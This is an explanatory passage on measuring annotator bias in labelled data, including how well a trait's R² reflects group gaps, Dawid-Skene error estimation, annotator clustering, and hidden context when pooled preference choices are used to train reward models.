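A trait such as age or party can shift the average label even if it explains only 2% of the variance in labels, so a low R² isn't enough reason to ignore it. Bias depends on the difference between groups' averages, while R² measures how well the trait predicts one person's label. That prediction can be poor even when the averages differ, because individual labels vary so much.

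Take yes-or-no labels for a comment that half the population finds offensive. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups whose rates differ by *g*, so one group's rate is 0.5 + *g*/2 and the other's is 0.5 − *g*/2. Each group is *g*/2 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is *g*²/4. The share that the trait explains is then

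R² = (*g*²/4) ÷ 0.25 = *g*²

If the trait explains 2% of the variance, the gap between the two groups, *g*, is the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14. One group marks the comment offensive 57% of the time and the other 43%. A pool drawn entirely from one group will miss the population's rate by 7 percentage points, however many annotators it has.

| Share of variance the trait explains | Gap between the groups | Error if the pool contains only one group |
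|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The error is smaller if the pool is only partly one-sided. With 80% of annotators from one group, it is 0.30 × 0.14, or about 0.04. The error is also smaller when labels are less evenly divided. If the population marks a comment offensive only 10% of the time, a trait that explains 2% of the variance produces a gap of about 0.08 and an error of about 0.04 in a one-sided pool.

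In POPQUORN, recorded traits accounted for about 4% of the disagreement about the same comment. If the labels were yes or no and all of that 4% came from one trait that split people into equal halves, the two halves' average labels would differ by 0.20, and a pool drawn from only one half would be off by 0.10. Several traits share the 4%, so each one's effect is probably smaller, but a pool can be unbalanced on several traits at once.

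The same arithmetic explains why *Beyond Demographics* could find no benefit from traits even if the makeup of the pool matters. With rates of 57% and 43%, someone who knows only an annotator's group and guesses that group's more common answer will be right 57% of the time, seven points better than a coin toss. A model that has already read the comment would gain less than that on most items, because most comments aren't so evenly divided. The paper's results are a good reason not to use demographics to predict individual annotators' answers, but they don't show that a team can recruit from one group and expect its average to match the population's.

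R² is also a poor guide to small groups. Suppose 5% of the population marks a comment offensive 30 percentage points more often than everyone else, and the overall rate is about 50%. The trait explains only 1.7% of the variance because so few people have it. A pool of annotators without the trait underestimates the population's rate by just 1.5 percentage points, but the group's rate by 30. This is partly why race explained so little in Sap and colleagues' first study, where only 13% of participants were Black. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the average difference between Black and white participants was almost as large as that between women and men, but it accounted for less than half as much variance.

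A team that has recorded a trait should therefore compare the groups' average labels, with enough annotators in each group for a meaningful comparison, and multiply the gap by the imbalance in its pool to estimate the bias. It can't do this for a trait it hasn't recorded. In POPQUORN, 68% of the variance is unexplained, and a hidden trait responsible for 2% would be very hard to notice. But such a trait could bias a one-sided pool as much as a recorded trait of the same size.

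## Estimating biases from each annotator's record when no trait is named

A hidden trait affects the labels of the people who have it, so a team can estimate each person's tendencies without knowing what causes them if the dataset shows which labels came from the same person. Annotators can stay anonymous if each has an ID number. Models that use these IDs predict labels better than models that use only demographics, so the records must contain differences that nobody has named.

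Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, examined the records of 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. One person marked 10.5% of their tweets sexist and another marked 93.0%. Each person labelled about 57 tweets, so chance would typically move someone's share by only six or seven points. But the annotators worked in groups of six, and no two groups saw the same tweets. A fair comparison needs people who labelled the same items, because someone who looks strict may otherwise just have received more sexist tweets.

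### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) made such comparisons in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their data came from five anaesthetists who read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. The anaesthetists often disagreed, and nobody knew the right ratings.

In their model, every item has one true label, which nobody has observed. Every annotator has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. For a yes-or-no question, the table needs only the rate at which the annotator says yes when the truth is yes and the rate at which they say yes when the truth is no. The model also needs the frequency of each true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists the model's two main assumptions: annotators behave the same way throughout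 the task, and their errors are independent of one another once the true label is fixed.

We know neither the true labels nor the error tables, but we can estimate each from the other. Dawid and Skene start with a guess and alternate between the two estimates, a method they call "slow but sure" in their abstract. GroupAnno, which adds group adjustments to annotators' error rates, uses the same kind of loop.

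Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla judge whether the writers of ten comments were being sarcastic, a question with a correct answer. The last three columns give the estimated probability that each comment is sarcastic.

| Who marked it sarcastic | Number of comments | At the start | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anna and Ben | 3 | 67% | 83% | 92% |
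| Anna only | 1 | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| Ben only | 1 | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| Nobody | 4 | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The starting estimates are the vote shares, which add up to 3.67 sarcastic and 6.33 sincere comments out of ten. Anna marked 3.33 of the 3.67 as sarcastic, so her estimated rate of catching sarcasm is 91%. She also marked 1.67 of the 6.33 sincere comments, a false-alarm rate of 26%. Ben's rates are the same. Carla caught 1 of the 3.67, or 27%, and had no false alarms.

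The next step uses these rates to improve the estimates for the comments. For a comment that Anna and Ben marked and Carla didn't, we multiply the overall share of each kind of comment by the probability of the three answers:

sarcastic: 0.367 × 0.909 × 0.909 × 0.727 = 0.220

sincere: 0.633 × 0.263 × 0.263 × 1 = 0.044

The probability that the comment is sarcastic is 0.220 ÷ (0.220 + 0.044), or 83%. The new probabilities give new error rates, and so on until the numbers stop changing. In the final estimates, Anna and Ben catch every sarcastic comment and wrongly flag 20% of the sincere ones, while Carla still catches only 27% of the sarcastic ones. Her "not sarcastic" counts for little against the other two, because she says it about most sarcastic comments as well. The calculation used no information about Carla except her ten answers (in practice, ten would be far too few).

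The method can also overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Category 1 contains 20% of all items, and the first two annotators wrongly choose it for 40% and 30% of category 2 items, respectively. The third annotator is right 90% of the time on category 1 and 80% of the time on category 2. The probability that the item belongs to category 1 is then only 11%.

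Passonneau and Carpenter also show that a biased annotator can be very informative. Someone who always answers a yes-or-no question wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, if the team knows which annotator is always wrong. Someone who says yes 90% of the time, whatever the truth is, provides no information, and the calculation gives their answers no effect.

At least three people need to label the same items. With yes-or-no labels, three annotators can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each annotator and the share of items whose true label is yes. Two annotators would provide only three numbers for five unknowns. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, reports that three annotators are enough if they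 label enough of the same items and their error tables meet a mathematical condition. For yes-or-no questions, the condition is that each annotator's answers depend at least partly on the true label.

Small datasets can still give badly overconfident results. The anaesthetists' data contain 315 ratings, from which the model has to estimate 63 unknowns. Patient 36 received four ratings of 3 and three of 4, but Dawid and Skene's estimate was a 4 with a probability of 1.00. In *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (2004), Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues reanalysed the ratings with mild assumptions about how often doctors are wrong, and found that a 3 was more likely, with a probability between 0.60 and 0.98 depending on the assumptions.

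Hidden traits cause a more basic problem, because people who share one tend to make errors on the same items. Suppose half of all comments are sarcastic, and three annotators each miss 20% of the sarcastic ones but never flag a sincere one. If all three answer "not sarcastic" and their errors are independent, the probability that the comment is sarcastic is under 1%. If all three miss the same comments, perhaps because none of them knows a certain running joke, the probability is 17%. The model assumes the errors are independent, so it will be too confident in the answer. It can estimate how much each person's labels lean toward one answer, but its estimates of the truth are least reliable when several annotators share an unnamed bias.

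### Two opposite explanations that fit equally well

In the ten-comment example, the final estimate is that 37.5% of comments are sarcastic. Anna and Ben mark all of the sarcastic comments and 20% of the sincere ones, while Carla marks 27% of the sarcastic comments and none of the sincere ones. Exchanging the two classes gives a version in which 62.5% of comments are sarcastic, Anna and Ben mark 20% of the sarcastic comments and all of the sincere ones, and Carla marks none of the sarcastic comments and 27% of the sincere ones.

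This is absurd, but it fits the data equally well. In both versions, the probability that nobody marks a comment is 0.625 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.40, which matches the 40% of comments that nobody marked. The other patterns match too. Statisticians call this label switching, and more data can't resolve it because the two versions predict the same answers for any number of comments.

The model therefore needs the assumption that annotators do better than chance. Swartz and colleagues compare several versions of this assumption. For yes-or-no questions, the strict version requires each annotator to be right more than half the time on both kinds of item. A weaker version requires only that they say "sarcastic" more often about sarcastic comments than about sincere ones. Either version rules out the absurd explanation, but Carla satisfies only the weaker one. A team that imposed the strict version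 would force her estimated catch rate up to at least 50%, hiding much of the tendency it was trying to measure.

Software usually builds in the assumption less rigidly. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for the popular statistics program Stan, recommends starting assumptions that favour better-than-chance annotators without requiring them. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts the loop with error tables in which everyone is nearly always right, which gave better results than the best of 30 random starts. In the example with Anna, Ben and Carla, the vote shares had the same effect.

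We can reasonably assume that annotators do better than chance on most factual questions. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of deliberately wrong labels in any dataset they had collected, but warned that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many annotators give wrong answers.

### Telling a slip from a lasting tendency

Two annotators can have identical error tables from a single round of labels even though they err for different reasons. For example, each might miss 30% of sarcastic comments, one at random and the other because they recognize exaggerated sarcasm but never dry understatement. If both label the same comments again, the first will miss about 30% of the ones they missed before, and the second will miss all of them.

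One of the anaesthetists in Dawid and Skene's data rated every patient three times, some weeks apart. The three ratings, which Swartz and colleagues reprint, were not all the same for 13 of the 45 patients. So some of this anaesthetist's disagreements with colleagues came just from inconsistency.

Chew and colleagues turn their four sources of variation into terms in a statistical model, where *i* is the annotator, *j* the item and *t* the occasion.

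| Term | What it varies with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β*ⱼ* | The item | A comment is ambiguous without its context |
| ρ*ᵢ* | The annotator | Carla misses sarcasm in every batch |
| σ*ᵢⱼₜ* | The annotator, item and occasion | David slips at the end of a long afternoon |
| δ*ᵢⱼ* | The annotator and item | Ben thinks a jab at bossiness is banter |

The first three terms add up to a score, which the model converts into a probability that the label is correct. The fourth term allows each annotator a personal reading of the item, which changes what counts as correct. If each person labels each item once, every label contains one δ and one σ, and no calculation can separate them. A second label of the same item from the same person has a new σ but the same δ.

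Chew and colleagues fitted versions of this model to VariErr, the dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and then, in a second round, judged everyone's reasoning. They defined errors in two ways. Under consensus truth, a label was wrong if it differed from the one with the most support in the second round. Under individual truth, it was wrong if the annotator later rejected their own reasoning for it.

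The spread between annotators had a standard deviation, in log-odds, of 0.30 under consensus truth and 1.19 under individual truth. Under consensus truth, an annotator one standard deviation below the average would make errors on a typical item 14% of the time, and one above it 23%. Under individual truth, the figures would be about 2% and 21%. By contrast, the spread between items fell from 0.74 under consensus truth to 0.05 under individual truth.

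The odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items under consensus truth, but only 0.68 times as high under individual truth. Annotators apparently stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when others disagreed. Some of the ninefold difference follows from how the researchers defined ambiguity, because they called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it.

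Chew and colleagues conclude that lasting differences between annotators explain this dataset better than a single shared truth. They may be right, but the figure of 1.19 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under individual truth, the same person writes the reasoning and judges it, so someone who is hard to convince will seem to make many errors. When the researchers analysed all the judgements together, they could separate the two roles, and the spread between people was 1.08 as judges but only 0.13 as labellers. So the four annotators probably differed much more in how strictly they judged reasoning than in how well they labelled.

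All these spreads also come from only four annotators, and a fifth could change them a lot. Although the model has a term for the labelling occasion, nobody in VariErr labelled the items twice. The two "trials" in the analysis are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which takes into account whether the reasoning made sense, so the reported spread of 0.22 between trials doesn't measure how often people make accidental errors. Chew and colleagues recommend that future projects collect repeated judgements. A team could do this with little extra work by giving each annotator a few dozen of their earlier items a month later.

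An annotator's lasting tendencies show up only over many items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tested whether a program could tell which VariErr annotator had written an explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time with one explanation and 96.4% with the average of 50. The test covered only explanations, but labels also need a large sample. If someone marks 40% of comments offensive in the long run, their share will typically be off by 22 percentage points in a sample of five comments and by seven in a sample of 50.

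### Grouping annotators who label alike

An error table treats all sarcastic comments alike, so it can't show that someone is lenient about insults between friends and strict about insults to strangers. Annotator embeddings can capture some of this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns for each annotator, as language models do for words.

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) gives each annotator a list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random and is added to the numbers that represent the text. The model predicts the annotator's label from the sum, and training adjusts both sets of numbers to improve the predictions. One version also moves two annotators' embeddings closer together when the annotators give an item the same label and further apart when they don't. *You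 Are What You Annotate* (2023) also gives each annotator a second list, averaged over the labels that person gave to other items.

An earlier design, by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran in 2022, uses the same text-processing layers for all annotators but gives each annotator a separate final layer. Each final layer learns from only one person's labels, which doesn't work well for people who have labelled few examples. On a set of offensive tweets with 819 annotators, the average F1 per annotator was 61.9 with separate layers and 69.7 with embeddings. A model that predicted the majority label for every annotator scored 66.8.

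To see what the embeddings had captured, Mokhberian and colleagues added 16 invented annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who never did. The two groups' embeddings were far apart, and the real annotators' positions also reflected how often they agreed with the majority. The embeddings are useful for spotting unusual annotators, but the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't separate noise from real disagreement, so a careless annotator and a thoughtful dissenter may well be placed close together.

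Once a team can measure how similarly people label, it can sort them into clusters. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* for 40 datasets in 18 languages, knowing the annotators only by anonymous IDs. They calculated how much each pair of annotators agreed on the items both had labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They subtracted this score from 1 to get a distance between the two people, then used a standard algorithm to group people who were close together. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, the algorithm sorted 11 annotators into groups of three, three and five.

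Belay and colleagues wanted to avoid training a separate model for every annotator, so they set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels that any item had, preferably an odd number to prevent ties. If that number is three, the algorithm will divide annotators into three groups whether or not three distinct kinds of annotator exist.

Mohammadi and colleagues grouped annotators by how often they said yes, how often they agreed with the majority and how evenly they divided their answers. They used the data to choose the number of clusters, and three fitted the English tweets best. One cluster had 75 people who marked 22% of tweets sexist on average, another had 224 who marked 44%, and the last had 49 who marked 64%. None of the clusters was associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country, so a team that balanced its pool on those traits could still have recruited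 too many or too few strict annotators.

For the Spanish tweets, two clusters fitted better, but the researchers chose three because using two put people with yes rates from 7% to 89% in the same group. The English clusters weren't sharply separated either, with a silhouette score of 0.43 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups. The clusters are probably best understood as slices of a continuous range from lenient to strict.

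A model that learns to imitate a cluster can exaggerate that cluster's tendencies. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a language model for each English cluster to prefer that cluster's label wherever the clusters disagreed. The model for the most lenient cluster then marked 1.5% of tweets sexist, against a target of 21.5%, and the model for the strictest marked 95.3%, against a target of 63.5%. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed largely corrected this.

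### What the record leaves unknown

Even a long record for every annotator doesn't show which side of a disagreement is right, how common a tendency is in the target population, what causes it, or how people outside the record would label. It also doesn't reveal a bias that everyone in the pool shares.

When annotators are divided on a question, Dawid and Skene's model, like GroupAnno, has to treat one side as mistaken, and which side depends on who is in the pool. If 70% of annotators are tolerant and 30% are strict, the estimated truth will tend to follow the tolerant group, or the strict group if the proportions are reversed.

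In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) collected eight judgements on each of 2,050 statements. They estimated a bias for each annotator and how strongly it affected that annotator's answers. For each statement, they then estimated the probability that a typical worker would choose each label, rather than a single true label. This is a better target for questions that divide people, but the typical worker still represents only the people they recruited.

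To correct its labels, a team needs to know a tendency's effect, its share of the pool and its share of the population, as with a hidden trait in a weighted pool. The annotators' record provides only the first two. In the English sexism data, the strictest cluster makes up 14% of the annotators and says yes about 26 percentage points more often than everyone else. If 14% of the target population is equally strict, this cluster causes no bias. If 40% is, the pool's overall rate of yes labels is about seven points too low. To estimate the population share, a team could ask a random sample of the population to label a few dozen of the same items, then see which cluster each person resembles.

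New annotators have no record from which to learn an embedding. *L2CU* (2026), a method for combining people's answers with a model's, matches newcomers to one of several profiles, each based on a pattern of errors that earlier annotators shared. A newcomer whose pattern of errors is unlike any earlier annotator's will get the wrong profile, however good the matching is.

### Turning a cluster into a named trait

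The cause of a tendency is the easiest unknown to investigate, because the team can go back and ask people. Take the two batches of annotators who marked 20% and 30% of the same comments offensive for no apparent reason. Suppose clustering shows that 60% of the first batch, but only 20% of the second, belong to a lenient group that marks 10% of comments offensive, while everyone else marks 35%. These figures account for the whole gap between the batches, but the team still doesn't know what kind of people the lenient annotators are.

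The team could begin by reading the comments on which the lenient group and the other annotators differ most. If many are insults between people playing a video game, the team might guess that the lenient annotators tend to be gamers. It could test this by surveying the lenient group and a similar number of other annotators about gaming, moderating forums, their views on free speech and so on. If 70% of the lenient group play online games regularly and 30% of the others do, gaming becomes the suspected trait.

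The team should test its guess on new annotators. If it asked the old ones 20 questions and used a 5% significance threshold, it would expect one false lead even if none of the answers were related to labeling. It also picked the lenient group because of its labels, so those labels can't be independent evidence of a difference. New annotators should be asked whether they play online games, among a few unrelated questions, and then label a common set of comments. If annotators' rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 35 gamers and 35 non-gamers would give the team an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

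If the gap appears, the team has a named trait to correct for. It can balance its next pool on gaming, ask about gaming in a survey of the site's users to work out weights, or mention gaming when asking annotators to predict other people's answers. Gaming might still be only a proxy for something else, such as age.

Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) carried out part of this process in *Voices in a Crowd*, using traits that earlier researchers had recorded. They trained models to predict individual annotators' labels from the text and the annotators' IDs, then clustered the models' internal representations of those labels. They used the recorded traits only after clustering, to check who had given the labels in each cluster. In one cluster from Luo and colleagues' global warming data, 66% of the labels came from Republicans, who made up 21% of the annotators.

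Most clusters were harder to identify. In the researchers' best result on a dataset about media bias, seven of the 19 clusters had a clearly different political mix from the dataset as a whole, and four had a different mix of education levels. At least eight clusters matched neither trait. They could reflect unrecorded traits or be accidents of the method, which the researchers say may sometimes have grouped labels by ID number instead of by opinion. The method also failed to separate very small groups, such as the 4% of annotators in the global warming data who chose "other" as their party.

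A survey may also find nothing because people in a cluster label alike for different reasons. Ben and Carla would both be in the lenient group, Ben because he doesn't mind mockery and Carla because she doesn't notice it. A team could tell them apart by asking each person to explain a few labels, but it must be able to contact its annotators. Many published datasets, including those that Belay and colleagues used, identify annotators only by anonymous IDs.

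## Hidden traits in the preference data used to train language models

Chatbot developers often show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, instead of asking for ratings. They usually pool the choices without recording who made them, so they can't estimate each annotator's tendencies. The reward model combines conflicting choices into one score per answer, and the way it does so can serve a minority badly even when the annotator pool is perfectly representative.

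### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the scores of two answers, *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), to the probability that an annotator prefers *a*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) ÷ (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all of them would leave every probability unchanged.

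Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that the formula assumes all annotators have the same preferences. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, the model treats them as one inconsistent person.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the model that learns from it. It could be the annotator's income, the day of the week or the instructions for that batch. A trait can be hidden context even if the team recorded it, as long as the reward model doesn't receive it. The term therefore covers both documented biases and biases nobody has named.

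### How pooled choices rank answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer is preferred to another. They assume unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn at random with equal probability, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The scores stop changing when each answer's predicted and actual win rates match on average. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answers that win most often end up with the highest scores.

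Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while others give different advice instead. Suppose 80% of users don't need aid and slightly prefer the other advice, while 20% badly need to hear about the grant. Utility here means how much an answer is worth to a user.

| Answer | Utility for the 80% | Utility for the 20% | Average utility | Share of choices won |
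|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid information | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Other advice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

The aid information has the higher average utility, but the other advice wins 80% of the time, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points higher. The table assumes that users always choose the answer they prefer. If their choices instead followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with users making more mistakes when they cared less, the other advice would still win 58% of the time.

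The annotator pool in this example has the same mix of incomes as the users, so weighting the labels to match the population would give every label a weight of 1 and change nothing. Representation and aggregation are separate problems. If users always choose what they prefer, the aid information is chosen most of the time only if low-income students make up more than half of the pool, but it has the higher average utility if they make up more than one in 11 users. When their share is between one in 11 and half, even a perfectly representative sample of users produces a reward model that gives the higher score to the answer with the lower average utility.

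Whether this is a mistake depends on what the labels are meant to show. If that is what most users would choose, the model is right. Measuring average utility instead requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, make a technical case for averaging utilities. A group's choices reveal only differences in utility, so we could add 5 to all of one group's utilities without changing any of its choices. But this might change which group looks worst off, and so change the result of a rule that helps that group. Under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only way to combine utilities that gives the same ranking after any such shift, and the plain average is the weighted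 sum that counts people equally. They still regard the choice of rule as a social and policy question.

With more than two answers, Borda count can also favour a compromise over answers with higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups judging summaries. The first group gives the long summary a utility of 4, the medium one 1 and the short one 0. The second gives the short summary 4, the medium one 1 and the long one 0. The third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary has the highest Borda count, because two of the three groups prefer it to the long one and two prefer it to the short one.

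The ranking can also depend on which answers the developers put up for comparison. In another of their examples, raising a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. To see how common this might be, they estimated political groups' utilities for the options in 1,519 Pew survey questions. For 306 of the questions, some change in how often each option was compared would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would alter the top choice. A team checking its annotators could easily miss this source of skew. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) sensibly counts the set of candidate answers as part of "ballot design".

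Pooling doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if deviations from each answer's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on its shape. Random slips can meet these conditions, but a lasting trait usually can't, because it shifts people's views of particular answers. In the student-aid example, utilities range from 0 to 10 for the aid information but only from 0 to 1 for the other advice.

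### Predicting a spread of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The probability that *a* beats *b* is then

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = Φ((μ*ₐ* − μ*ᵦ*) ÷ √(σ*ₐ*² + σ*ᵦ*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are one point apart, *a* wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. The other version assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of possible scores.

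Choices between two answers can reveal a spread in an answer's utility if that answer is compared with many others. In a simulation, the researchers gave each answer a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone agreed that an answer's utility was its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden variable made the utility either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. An answer numbered 0.9 therefore has a utility of either 1.8 or zero, so it beats an answer numbered 0.1 half the time and an answer numbered 0.7 half the time. No single score for the 0.9 answer fits these results, because the 0.7 answer always beats the 0.1 answer. A wide spread does fit, and the method correctly predicted wide spreads for the answers above 0.8.

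The method also provides a summary for a whole dataset, again called *r*²:

*r*² = variance of the mean scores ÷ (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

If the mean scores have a variance of 4 and the scores for a typical answer have a variance of 1, *r*² is 0.8. The method attributes the remaining 0.2 of the variation to hidden context.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the instruction for each comparison, so the instruction is hidden context.

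| Training data | *r*² with a mean and standard deviation | *r*² with a fixed set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of the method gave the lowest *r*² for the mixed data, with no input indicating that it was mixed. But a team with only one dataset would struggle to interpret its *r*². A value of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other, so there is no general threshold below which a team should worry. The measure seems most useful for applying the same version of the method to similar datasets, such as two batches from different recruitment drives, and comparing the results.

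Researchers can also use the spread of predicted scores to make a reward model more cautious. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their predicted scores instead of the mean, the model preferred harmful answers less often, with little or no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

A low *r*² shows that something is missing from the reward model's input, but not what it is. In this test, the researchers already knew there were two sets of instructions. In an ordinary dataset, the same figure could come from differences in annotators' politics, income, carefulness or reading of an instruction. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers with the widest spreads for clues.

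### Whether the same people lose each time

The method predicts a separate spread for each answer and doesn't account for how one person's preferences are related across answers. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) call this missing element "persistent annotator identity" in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*.

Suppose a robot can carry out any two of three steps, and two equally large groups judge them. Steps A and B are each worth 10 to the first group and 0 to the second, while step C is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. Each step therefore has the same spread of values, with half the people at 10 and half at 0. But A and B together give the first group 20 and the second 0, while B and C together give each group 10. A model that represents only the spread for each step can't distinguish the fair plan from the unfair one.

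Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues concede that this is not an issue when a language model is judged on single answers, since the risk of an answer depends only on its own spread. That is true of each answer, but it seems too generous for a chatbot as a whole. If each of 100 answers fails 20% of users, it matters a great deal whether a different 20% lose out each time or always the same low-income students.

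One alternative is to learn a set of reward functions or policies (rules for how to act), so that each group's preferences stay together in one member of the set. The algorithm starts with random candidates and puts the annotators' choices in a random order. It drops the candidates that disagree with the first choice, then those that disagree with the second, and so on, skipping any choice that would eliminate all the remaining candidates. Because the order is random, a minority's choices sometimes come first, which favours candidates that agree with them. The algorithm then makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats the process.

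If annotators make no mistakes, the best policy for each hidden group is provably Pareto-optimal, which roughly means that no other policy satisfies all of the same choices and more. However, a Pareto-optimal policy need not match any real group. Real annotators also make mistakes, so some Pareto-optimal policies may reflect those mistakes.

### What anonymous choices leave open

In the student-aid example, 80% of choices favour the other advice. Suppose the 20% who prefer the aid information value it at 1 instead of 10. Average utility then favours the other advice, by 0.8 to 0.2. If people always choose what they prefer, their choices are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can distinguish the cases from the choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the higher average utility.

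People slip less often when they care more, so their slips carry some information about how strongly they prefer an answer, but Shirali and colleagues show that this isn't enough to recover the ranking of answers by average utility. They assume at least two answers, at least two types of user, and a probability of choosing an answer that changes smoothly with its utility. Under these conditions, no algorithm working from anonymous choices is guaranteed to find that ranking even slightly more often than chance, if the number of choices it needs may depend only on the average utilities.

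One of their proofs adds users who are indifferent and choose at random. Suppose these users make up 99% of the population, and the students in the example make up the other 1% but feel everything 100 times as strongly. The average utilities are still 2.0 and 0.8, but the other advice now wins 50.3% of choices. If the students are 0.01% of users and feel everything 10,000 times as strongly, it wins 50.003%. As the students' share shrinks, the win rate approaches 50%, whatever the average utilities are.

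Anonymous choices also don't show what kind of disagreement they contain. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study a model in which each annotator has a stable type and may prefer either answer or have no preference. Someone with no preference who has to choose tosses a fair coin. Under this model, an 80–20 split could arise in at least three ways:

| What the annotators are like | How the 80% arises |
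|---|---|
| Everyone has the same mild preference | Each person picks the favourite 80% of the time |
| The pool has a lasting split | 80% always pick the favourite and 20% never do |
| Many people have no preference | 60% always pick the favourite and 40% toss a coin |

They prove that the choices identify only the average direction of preference, μ, which is the favourite's share minus the other answer's share, or 0.6 here. The share with no preference, α, could be anything from 0 to 1 − |μ|, or 0.4. The amount of lasting disagreement, τ, could be anything from 0 to 1 − α − μ². (τ is the variance between annotators in their average answer, counting the two choices as 1 and −1 and no preference as 0.)

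Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can use anonymous choices to recover how much people differ in their strength of preference, even with unlimited data. An M-estimator is any method that minimises a total loss over the data, which includes most machine learning. Distributional preference learning still produces a spread because it assumes the spread has a particular form and counts annotators' slips as part of it. A wide spread therefore doesn't measure how much annotators differ, though it is a reason to investigate.

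### Asking for more than one choice between two answers

As with ordinary labels, asking some annotators the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from slips. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ ÷ 2

With an 80–20 split, two random annotators disagree 32% of the time. If annotators also contradict their own earlier choice 32% of the time, there is no lasting disagreement between them. If they contradict themselves only 12% of the time, the difference between the two rates is 20 points and τ is 0.40. The proof assumes that an annotator's second choice is independent of the first once their type is fixed. If an annotator remembers a mistaken first choice and repeats it, the mistake will look like a lasting preference.

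Repeating comparisons doesn't show how many people have no preference, so the team also has to let annotators say they have none. Together, the two changes identify all three quantities. The researchers tested their results only on simulated data. Most preference datasets also have too few labels per comparison to estimate τ for each one, but a team could estimate the average τ by repeating a random sample of comparisons.

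Another option is to show each annotator three answers and ask for the best. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that answers have known features, such as length and formality, and that each person's reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights differ between people, and the goal is to learn their distribution.

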